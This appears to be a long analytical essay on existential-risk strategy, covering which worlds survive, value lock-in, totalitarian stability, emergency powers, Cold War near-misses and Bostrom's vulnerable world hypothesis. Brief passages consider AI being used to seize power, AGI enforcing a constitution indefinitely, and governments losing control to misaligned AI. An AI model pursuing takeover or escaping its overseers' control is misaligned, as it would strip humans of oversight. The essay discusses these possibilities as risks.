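In a 2022 comment on Trammell's post, Lukas Gloor suspected that there was "something a bit fishy" about imagining only the worlds where one's own contribution is decisive. The covariance formula instead averages over every kind of world, and those where the intervention makes no difference add nothing to the sum.

The 95% figure is the probability that the world is badly run given that the intervention averted a catastrophe, and people normally never find out whether it did. Someone deciding whether to fund the intervention should still think the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run, and should use those even odds when estimating any effects besides preventing extinction.

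When an intervention mostly saves bad worlds, its other effects may matter more than the risk it reduces, because they occur in all the surviving worlds, including those that would have survived anyway. In the example, cutting risk in proportion to the danger, by one point on average, raises the expected value of the future by 0.019 points. A project that reduced no risk but raised the value of well-run futures from 19% to 19.04% would do slightly more good.

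Gloor often used Trammell's reasoning but was unsure that it ever led to useful conclusions, since it matters most when people are very uncertain, and very uncertain people rarely have much impact. Gloor did suggest using it to choose measures that work well together. For example, research on AI alignment matters most in worlds where the problem is hard enough that somebody would otherwise build a dangerous system, but not so hard that research is useless. Making developers more cautious would also help in those worlds. An earlier commenter had reasoned in the same way about bioterrorism. If a defence against current biological techniques does prevent extinction, there are probably more people who want to cause mass harm than anyone thought, so defences that work whatever technology attackers use would be better.

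#### One's own choice as evidence

Trammell also asked whether the decision to reduce a risk should count as evidence about the future. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by how good the world is likely to be, given that one performs the act. If saving the world would do more harm than good, but people who try to save it are more common in worlds with good futures, the attempt could be right under evidential theory and wrong under causal theory.

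A small correlation can have a large effect. Suppose someone in your position would work on preventing nuclear war with probability 60% in a well-run world and 40% in a badly run one. Deciding to do the work raises the probability that the world is well run from 50% to 60%, and deciding not to lowers it to 40%. Before counting any effect of the work, the expected value of the future is about 11.4% if you do it and 7.8% if you don't. That 3.6-point gap is nearly two hundred times the 0.019-point gain from cutting the average risk by one point, in proportion to each world's danger.

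Causal decision theorists ignore the gap because your decision does not cause the world to be well run. Even evidential decision theorists might give it little weight, since people who already know their own motives may learn almost nothing new from their choice. A commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* asked why our efforts to restrain malicious people should not be evidence that others will restrain them in future. Trammell declined to take a side, for fear of starting "a big decision theory debate".

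The choice between the theories matters much less for the value of the rescue itself. With the same correlation, the expected value of a saved world rises only from 1.9% to about 2.3%.

### If survival is unlikely

We have assumed so far that the chance of survival is fairly high. MacAskill cites estimates of 1% and about 4% for extinction risk, and Ord's estimate of about 16% for existential risk. MacAskill says the case for working on flourishing does not hold for someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely. A commenter, Seth Herd, argued that anyone who looks closely at the difficulty of aligning AI will find estimates of disaster risk below 10% untenable.

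The quality of the surviving future can still matter when the chance of survival is very low. If the chance is 1%, making survival certain would multiply the expected value of the future by 100, and so would making the surviving futures 100 times as good. But survival, when it is this unlikely, would be strong evidence that something unusual had happened.

Suppose 95% of possible worlds develop roughly as expected and have a 0.1% chance of surviving. The other 5% take a strange turn and have a 20% chance. The overall chance of survival is about 1.1%, and 91% of the surviving worlds are strange ones. In these worlds, somebody might have used AI to seize power, terrorists might have stopped AI development by attacking data centres, or civilization might have collapsed and lost most of its knowledge. People who want to improve the future in surviving worlds have to plan for ones like these,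 where current trends and models are a poor guide.

Evidence that humanity survives may even change moral beliefs. Suppose we are unsure whether humans are special in some deep way. If they are, machines are less likely to be able to match human intelligence, and animals are less likely to matter as much as people. A world where machines cannot match us is safer from AI, so survival is evidence that humans are special, and therefore that animals matter less than people. If these claims are moderately strongly linked, someone who began with a 50% credence that animals matter equally might end with about 36%.

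Worlds that avoid extinction need not be unusual in every way. If survival depended only on the random numbers that start the training of one AI system, the surviving worlds would look ordinary apart from having lucky numbers. But if survival required a coup or a collapse, those worlds would differ in many other ways too.

The worlds in which humanity survives would also differ from one another. If governments of ordinary competence would let AI destroy humanity, humanity might survive because governments were unusually wise and responded to early warnings, or because they were unusually foolish and fought a nuclear war that halted AI development. Shifting power from AI companies to governments would probably improve the future in the first case and worsen it in the second. People who agree about the chance of survival could still disagree about whether to make that shift, because they expect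 different kinds of worlds to survive.

The event that saves the world might also undo earlier efforts to improve it. If current policies lead to extinction, a surviving world has probably replaced them, along with any reforms people had made to them. People could bet on a particular event and prepare for it. Someone who thinks a coup is the most likely way to survive could try to influence who could carry one out, but that work would be wasted if terrorists destroyed the data centres first.

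## Lock-in and lasting totalitarian rule

A coup or an emergency government that saves the world may do harm for a few years or forever. The Strong World Government, which removed a 1% risk of extinction and made society 5% worse, was a mistake only if the loss had more than a 20% chance of being permanent. Estimating that chance requires knowing why past regimes ended and whether the same causes will still operate.

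### What lock-in means

Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power can no longer change, or are very unlikely to change, for a very long time, because the things that normally bring change have stopped working. A monarchy that survived for five centuries was not locked in if losing a single battle could have ended it at any point.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill uses a more exact definition from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run form was quite uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world after the invention of superintelligent AI, the winner might rewrite its constitution many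 times, but its victory could still limit the kinds of constitution the world would ever have. The definition also covers rulers who could give up power at any moment but never will.

A rival, an invasion or the dictator's death can end an ordinary dictatorship, so it isn't locked in. Stable totalitarianism, a worldwide regime of near-total control that lasts for a very long time, would have to survive all of these. Extinction lasts without upkeep, whereas any regime must keep its police loyal and its equipment working. Lock-in can also preserve good things, such as a ban on slavery that nobody could repeal.

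### Why totalitarian regimes ended

In his chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan describes totalitarian governments as trying to turn people with selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. They impose an all-embracing ideology through a single party, police terror and control of the economy. They killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. Caplan asks whether such governments are inherently short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

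Misery did not end totalitarian rule in Germany, the Soviet Union or China. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when reform began. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and lost power only because he lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors made the changes. Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and the country went from totalitarian to merely authoritarian. In 1985 the Soviet leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union broke up six years later.

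Caplan thinks the successors lost faith largely because freer countries existed alongside theirs. News of richer and happier lives leaked in, and senior officials were especially likely to see those lives firsthand. A regime could limit this exposure by cutting itself off, as Communist Albania did, but it would then learn nothing from abroad and might fall so far behind that its neighbours could remove it at little risk.

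Caplan acknowledges that his evidence is thin, because the Soviet bloc collapsed together and counts as roughly one observation. North Korea fits his account badly, since power there has passed from father to son twice without liberalization. When one family controls the succession, a new leader need not be more moderate, even if the country has free and much richer neighbours.

A world government that turned totalitarian would have no rival states to check it. Its elites would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable, though one of them might liberalize and make the others look bad.

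Technology could remove the problem of succession. Life extension would keep the original leader in place, and brain scans or genetic tests might keep secret sceptics out of the party. Caplan thinks better surveillance of the public would matter much less. After Stalin, the Soviet state kept the nation in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real threat to the regime came from doubters near the top.

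Caplan estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

| Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| None beyond what Caplan knew in 2008 | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap and accurate, and parents control its use | 3% |
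| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

Caplan calls these estimates guesswork, but they should still be consistent with each other. If uniting the world carries a 25% risk and the overall risk is 5%, the chance of unification can be at most about 20%. Yet Caplan writes that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than an even chance, the overall risk should be above 12.5%, unless he means a looser government under which countries still exist.

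How far beyond a thousand years the regime would last also matters. Suppose humanity has 100 centuries ahead of it and a totalitarian government would make ten of them worthless. A 25% chance of such a government lowers the future's expected value by 2.5%, so uniting the world would be worthwhile if it removed a one-off extinction risk of more than 2.5%. If the regime started soon and never ended, the risk removed would have to exceed about 25%.

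A totalitarian government might not be good at preventing extinction. People under one are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Stalin's government also developed nuclear weapons very quickly once they became the economy's top priority. Such a government would probably be better at building an asteroid defence than at learning about a laboratory accident in time to respond.

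### How AI could keep a regime in place

The internal checks in Caplan's account depend on people, who die, travel and change their minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a regime could hand enforcement to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically any intellectual work a human can. MacAskill describes how a dominant world power might use AGI to enforce a constitution indefinitely.

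The government builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It then puts the AGI in charge of the country, or builds military and police robots that obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI. These robots also prevent anyone from building disloyal ones. The government stores copies of the AGI in many places, so no single attack can destroy them all. The working systems may change as they learn, so the government regularly reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill likens this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

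Digital storage makes this possible because computers can compare copies and correct the ones that differ. They can therefore preserve founders' intentions more accurately than any human institution can. Suppose, for example, that each copy has a one in a thousand chance of an error at a given position between checks, and that errors occur independently. The chance that most copies are wrong at that position is about three in a million with three copies and about one in eight trillion with nine.

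Comparing copies corrects only random damage, though. If the AGI misunderstood the constitution from the beginning, every copy would have the same fault. The plan also requires engineers who can give an AGI exactly the goal they intend. A government that tried the plan before its engineers could do this might lose control to its own AI.

A ruler might instead stay in power personally. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate it closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. This arrangement might be unstable, because every copy would presumably share Stalin's ambition and his distrust of colleagues. An AI that cared about the constitution and had no wish to rule would be safer for the regime.

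Rulers could also design their subjects to support them. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose preferences somebody has chosen. A ruler with such loyal subjects would not need a secret police, so a dictatorship could be locked in without being totalitarian. Free societies might lock in their values too, if each generation gave the next its own moral views and no room to disagree.

Lock-in could also happen without a single world government. Two countries could build their armies and police forces to obey the same treaty, provided each could inspect the other's AI systems. MacAskill thinks both might want this, to avoid war. Such a treaty could be as hard to undo as a tyranny, even if both countries had entered it voluntarily.

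### Whether it could happen this century

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely its possible values are spread, to fall by about a third this century. Most of the fall would come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. His argument depends on AGI arriving soon and then speeding up other technology. In 2025 he cited forecasts from the website Metaculus that put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Rapid progress could turn one country's small lead into dominance, and dangerous new inventions would give its leaders a reason to secure their power, at least temporarily.

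Temporary power might be enough to establish lasting rule. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure its rule for another twenty, then use those twenty to prepare for the next forty. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

A regime's chance of lasting depends heavily on whether its risk of collapse falls over time. A regime with a 10% chance of collapse in every decade has about one chance in 38,000 of lasting a thousand years. If the chance is instead 10% over the first ten years, 10% over the next twenty, 10% over the next forty, and so on, the regime has a 12% chance of surviving twenty such periods, or more than ten million years.

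There is little historical evidence of such a fall in risk. MacAskill lists rulers who tried to entrench their beliefs, but some of them failed. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. Destroying a minority is easier than stopping a majority from ever changing its mind, and the crusade that Pope Innocent III began against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, did succeed. The sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

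MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows only that a period of change can end. The stronger argument is that the causes of change could disappear. Rulers could stop dying, rival states could lose their independence, and scientists could run out of things to discover. The claim about science is the least reliable, because a government could never be sure that no disruptive discoveries remained.

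A regime could fail in many other ways. An AI's interpretation of its constitution might drift as it met unforeseen cases, the people who maintained the AI might rebel, or a natural disaster might destroy its infrastructure. A regime would have at least an even chance of lasting a million years only if its total risk of collapse averaged no more than about one in 1.4 million per year. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, points out that the regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate competition, resistance and social change, which it calls "a tall order".

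Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Riedel, whose informal notes Karnofsky had used, later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, which supplies much of the missing detail about AI but cannot test the argument.

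The economist Robin Hanson makes a different objection in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, which is that MacAskill combines two processes. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid change, or free competition in a stable universe might eventually favour whichever values compete best. Competition could stop values from changing without anyone planning it. But if the same values would win from almost any starting point, it would matter little who was in charge this century.

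History is good evidence that regimes relying on mortal leaders and human soldiers do not last forever. It is much weaker evidence about regimes that can do without them, since none has existed. The likelihood of lock-in this century therefore depends mainly on whether AI becomes both capable and obedient, and on how many independent powers remain when it does.

### Whether emergency powers outlast emergencies

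Many measures against extinction would begin as emergency measures, which governments have long used. In *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Their revised paper, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), puts the figure at 75%. This is a relative increase. If 2% of democracies began to erode in an ordinary year, 3.5% would do so under an emergency, and most emergencies would still not lead to erosion.

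Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) explains the two political scientists' earlier version. They examined 54 cases in which expert ratings showed democracy eroding substantially or breaking down, and controlled for influences such as economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with a state of emergency, democracy later collapsed in 86% of cases.

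The emergencies may not have caused the declines. A leader who already wants to weaken democracy has a reason to declare an emergency, and a violent crisis could lead to both an emergency and a decline in democracy. Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Turkey shows how hard it is to tell cause from symptom. President Erdoğan used the emergency after the failed coup of 2016 to jail more than 40,000 people. But according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, the government had already been tightening its control over the courts and the media for years.

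Natural disasters are a useful comparison because governments do not choose when they happen. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, found that political turmoil is more likely than a natural disaster to lead to a state of emergency that violates the country's constitution. Leaders may therefore be more inclined to abuse emergency powers when the crisis is political, although violating the constitution does not necessarily cause a lasting decline in democracy. But Rafael Trujillo used a hurricane in 1930 as a pretext for martial law in the Dominican Republic and then ruled for decades, as Bjørnskov and Voigt recount in *State of Emergency* (2024).

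The comparison is only partly reassuring for extinction risks, because they include man-made threats, such as terrorists with engineered viruses, as well as natural disasters, such as a supervolcano. A government fighting such terrorists could describe its opponents as suspects, and it could never show that no terrorists were left.

Bjørnskov and colleagues identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or about 13%, as unlawful, including emergencies that governments kept going beyond the constitutional limit. The large majority were lawful, but a government can prolong an emergency by renewing it lawfully or changing the law. The Israel Democracy Institute reports that Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary repeatedly amended the rules and, from 2015, kept successive emergencies in force over migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine. Bjørnskov and Voigt find that a country takes longer to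 return to its earlier state when an emergency gives its executive more additional power.

People have reversed such measures in other cases. In the 1970s Indira Gandhi's government amended India's constitution to limit the courts' power to review emergencies, but the country later undid the amendment. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk-Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to take over the parliament building. The attempt failed within a night because large crowds turned out, parliamentary staff acted together and some of the security forces hesitated, which machine soldiers loyal to the president would not have done.

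### A checklist for judging safety measures

The history of totalitarianism, the argument about AI and the record of emergencies together suggest some conditions that make a protective measure hard to reverse:

- The danger has no clear end, so there is never an obvious time to stop.
- The measure continues unless somebody repeals it, instead of expiring unless somebody renews it.
- The people who hold the new powers also decide whether the danger has passed.
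- They can use those powers against anyone who campaigns to remove them.
- No independent country remains to offer a comparison, a refuge or outside pressure.
- Leaders never have to hand over power, or can choose successors who share their views.
- Enforcement no longer depends on large numbers of people who could refuse to take part.
- Switching the measure off, even briefly, would expose humanity to extinction.

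Even well-meaning rulers would have a reason to stay in power, because switching off monitoring would be dangerous. If anyone could build a doomsday virus within a week, a world that relied on monitoring could not safely try a month without it. It would first need another defence, such as vaccines that worked against any virus.

An open-ended threat and a law with no expiry date could keep a measure in force for decades. To keep it in force for thousands of years, rulers would probably also need to have no foreign rivals, no unreliable successors and no soldiers who might disobey.

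## Survival by luck

A police state can outlast the danger that brought it in. A world that survives by luck avoids this problem because it never builds one. But survival by luck can mean three things, and they leave the survivors in different positions. With the doomsday virus, for example:

- The danger was never as great as people feared. The virus turns out to be biologically impossible.
- The danger was real but happened not to strike. Thousands of people could have built the virus, and none of them tried.
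- A chance act stopped a disaster that was already under way. A terrorist finished the virus, but a cleaner unplugged the freezer that held it.

If the virus is impossible, the survivors can forget about it. Otherwise, somebody could build it next year.

### The submarine and the false alarm

The best-known case of survival by luck occurred on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. American ships and aircraft were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Sargasso Sea and dropping small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a torpedo with a 15-kiloton nuclear warhead. *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003) reports that sailors were fainting as carbon dioxide built up, and that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might have started.

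Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002) includes the recollections of Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board. Orlov remembered Savitsky shouting, "We will die, but we will sink them all", then calming down, consulting two officers and deciding to surface. One of the two was Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade. Orlov describes a consultation, whereas Ord writes that Arkhipov refused consent.

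Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, gave a different account (National Security Archive, 2022). In his version, the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead with searchlights on and guns firing. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

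According to Peace News's summary of the historian Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly*, B-59's navigator and torpedo officer both said that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the submarine was still submerged, then changed his mind. There may therefore have been two close calls that day.

How close they came is uncertain. Drent warns that the submariners' reminiscences, recorded about forty years later, contain some tall tales, and notes Mozgovoi's statement that only a special order from the defence minister could authorize a nuclear torpedo. But the National Security Archive (2012) reports that the captains had oral instructions to use the weapon if an American attack holed the hull. The sources also disagree about whether Savitsky had received the American notice explaining the signal charges. In his only known public account, a 1997 talk, Arkhipov mentioned neither the nuclear torpedo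 nor his own role. He did suggest that a captain under such fire could have dived by instinct, and that nobody below would then have asked whether the aircraft was shooting at the submarine or past it.

There is good evidence that Savitsky, an exhausted captain, called for a nuclear weapon, but weaker evidence that only Arkhipov stopped him from using it. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) concluded that a chain of accidents at sea could have started a global nuclear war. Such a war might still not have caused extinction. Suppose, with invented figures, that Savitsky had a 20% chance of firing without Arkhipov there, that firing had a 50% chance of leading to full nuclear war, and that such a war had a 5% chance of killing everyone. Arkhipov's presence would then have removed a 10% risk of nuclear war and a 0.5% risk of extinction. The brigade had spread its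 staff officers over four submarines, so he could easily have been on another one.

The other famous case is the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. Early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at a bunker near Moscow, had a hunch that the alarm was false and reported it as false. Physics Today describes the incident as a near nuclear war, and Russia Matters credits Petrov with preventing a nuclear war in the ten minutes he had to decide.

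Sceptics reply that Petrov had no power to launch anything. Several command centres above his would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Chatham House takes a middle position, which seems the most plausible. Had Petrov confirmed the attack, his superiors might have issued a preliminary command, preparing the chain of command to pass on a launch order. That would not have started a war, but it would have made a further mistake more dangerous, only three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner. If the sceptics are right, the world's luck in 1983 was mainly that the danger was smaller than it looked.

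### What luck leaves in place

The two rescues required no one to give up freedom, but they left the missiles in place. The escape on B-59 could not even serve as a warning, because the Americans did not know about it and the Soviet commanders left it out of the report they drafted that December and tried to suppress the story for almost forty years.

Jebari and Adler (2025) show in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that if Ord's estimate of a one in six risk this century applied to every century, the chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years would be about 84%. In Thorstad's simple model of constant risk, a world with this risk would survive five more centuries on average, and getting through this century by luck would not raise that average.

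Relying on luck is more attractive while waiting for something better. Suppose a repressive safeguard is available today, and a harmless one, such as a vaccine against every possible virus, will arrive in a century. Either would permanently end all the danger. By the earlier rule for one-off risks, waiting is the better choice only if the repressive safeguard would permanently destroy more than about 17% of the future's value. That threshold rises to 31% if the harmless safeguard is two centuries away, and to 84% if it is ten centuries away.

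### Whether the risk will fall

According to the time of perils hypothesis, humanity will not need to be lucky for long. Jebari and Adler divide the hypothesis into two claims. The first, which few people dispute, is that extinction risk is higher now than at any earlier time in human history. The second is that the risk will fall drastically and permanently if civilization survives the next few centuries.

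The second claim matters because, as Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward*, a high risk makes it less valuable to reduce the danger now, unless the risk later falls. In the simple model, each century is worth v and carries a risk r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by f × r. If the world survives, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. Multiplying the two gives f × v. The r cancels out because a higher risk leaves more risk to remove but also shortens the expected future. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century's value, whether the risk is 20% or 2%.

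The effect is stronger when the reduction in risk is measured in percentage points. Removing one point of risk is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20% and half a century when it is 2%. The effect is stronger still if later centuries are worth more. If a century's value grows with the square of its number, counting this century as the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of this century when the risk is 20%, and 49,950 times when it is 0.2%.

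A later fall in risk can change this. The table gives Thorstad's figures for the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%. The risk stays at 20% in each later century of the dangerous period and then falls to the level in the first column.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
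| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The reduction is very valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, almost any precaution is worth taking. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

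Anyone who expects a long future therefore has to say what will bring the risk down, and most answers describe ways to survive that have their own drawbacks. The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its technology, and Ord hopes that civilization as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks these hopes lack detail. Governments could give more weight to future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are, so such a government would have to overrule them.

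Thorstad argues that if a country with 5% of the world's people became a world state, it would have only twenty times as many people to protect. On Ord's estimates, total risk would have to fall by a factor of more than 1,600 to reach the natural level of about one in ten thousand per century. But this comparison covers only a world state's stronger incentive to reduce risk. Jebari and Adler argue that world governance would also reduce risk by ending the arms races that cause much of it.

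Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic answer. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should move workers and research from making consumer goods to making the world safer. Risk would rise at first and then fall towards zero, as some economists expect pollution to do. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but doubts it for three reasons:

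- Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas the dangers that worry pessimists most come from new technology.
- Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it.
- The result assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country would prefer to leave the expense to others.

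People have also suggested that space settlement, or an AI that puts civilization under one controller, could end the danger. The risk could fall by luck too, for instance if AI reached a technical plateau before it became dangerous. This would require no sacrifice, but nobody can plan for luck to reduce the risk.

### What survivors can learn from their luck

Survival alone is weak evidence that a world is well run. In the earlier example of 1,000 worlds, half were well run at the start, as were 61% of those that survived without help. A narrow escape suggests much more strongly that a world is badly run. If narrow escapes are as concentrated in badly run worlds as catastrophes are, a world that has just had a narrow escape is 95% likely to be badly run.

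That figure assumes the rescue was pure chance. Petrov's decision was partly skill, since he knew from experience that the warning system was unreliable. According to Peace News, Savitsky needed the agreement of two other officers to fire. If so, the navy deserves some credit for a check that worked, though it also deserves blame for sending nuclear torpedoes into a blockade with unclear orders.

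Survivors may also misjudge how much danger they were in. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, point out that a catastrophe that kills all observers on a planet leaves nobody there to find evidence of it. They imagine a supervolcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption, and humanity survives the eruption on 50 of the others. An eruption therefore appears in the records of 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or one in eleven. Survivors who took that frequency as the probability of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

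The paper mainly concerns natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, whose frequency scientists estimate partly from traces on Earth. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survivors' long survival is also evidence about the risk. Suppose a planet's record shows two eruptions in 22 periods, and the true chance per period is either one in two or one in eleven. Among surviving planets, the higher-risk ones are about 15 times as likely to have that record. But a higher-risk planet is about 79,000 times less likely to have survived all 22 periods. Together, the evidence favours the lower risk by about 5,000 to one, the same ratio that an ordinary reading of the record gives.

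Defenders of the anthropic shadow can argue that survival is not evidence, because survivors could not have observed anything else. Thomas responds by imagining a Martian who studies Earth's record from safety. The Martian could have seen Earth die, so Earth's survival is clearly evidence for her, and people on Earth have essentially the same information. This is a strong reply, although some theories of how to reason from one's own existence reject it.

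The anthropic shadow has little effect on estimates of the risk of nuclear war. If such a war had a 50% chance of happening and humanity had a 90% chance of surviving it, the formula of Ćirković and colleagues implies that we would underestimate the war's probability by only about 6%. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is ordinary evidence about the risk, but it is weak. Eight decades without such a war are only about twice as likely if the risk is 1% per decade as if it is 10%.

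Ordinary causes probably mislead survivors more. Governments hide their narrow escapes, as the Soviet navy did, and people who survive a crisis may credit their own skill. *The unbearable lightness of luck*, a review of research on nuclear crises, warns that such overconfidence in human control over nuclear weapons is dangerous.

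## Survival through surveillance

To avoid relying on luck, a world could try to catch every attacker before an attack began. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) argues that it might have no other choice. The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks luck, rather than careful policy, explains why nobody has drawn a black one.

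### The vulnerable world hypothesis

According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define this condition:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
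- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or as world output falling by more than half for over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. But the threshold is far below extinction, which affects how much surveillance the hypothesis can justify.

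The paper describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | Source of the danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb that anyone can make at home |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have an incentive to cause it | Nuclear weapons that favour whoever strikes first |
| 2b | A great many actors have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up | A climate far more sensitive to greenhouse gases than ours |
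| 0 | The technology carries a hidden risk, and its users cause a disaster by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Surveillance mainly defends against Type 1 vulnerabilities, in which individuals or small groups could cause mass destruction. Protecting against Type 2a vulnerabilities takes effective global governance, Bostrom's second requirement, because the danger comes from the states doing the surveillance. Stronger control at home could even make wars between states worse, since the deadliest wars depended on governments that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

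### Why secrecy, bans and deterrence could fail

The main example of Type 1 is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to make such a bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

Szilard might first ask other physicists not to publish related work. Few would listen unless he said why, but doing so would spread the secret. A government could ban nuclear physics, but it could not explain the ban in public, and the physicists it had put out of work would wonder what was so dangerous. Some would work out the secret, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. The government could seize batteries and window panes, but pieces of glass would lie about the landscape for years.

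Deterrence fails because some people do not care about being punished. Bostrom finds it plausible that this is true of more than one person in a million. In a population of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If a few hundred of them each destroyed a city, even without coordinating, they would devastate civilization.

Bostrom suggests that persuading half of these people to change their minds might cut Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new technology would require one attacker or thousands to cause a catastrophe. If each order of magnitude is equally likely, halving their number makes a difference of only 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 5% to 10% of a range that covers three to six.

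Stopping all research would prevent the invention of technologies that destroy civilisation by default, but Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but this may only delay catastrophe if destruction remains easier than defence.

### The High-tech Panopticon

The remaining option is to stop people while they are preparing an attack. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the system passes the recording to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station. The officer can question the wearer through the tag or send an inspector, a police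 unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. AI and human supervisors watch the officers.

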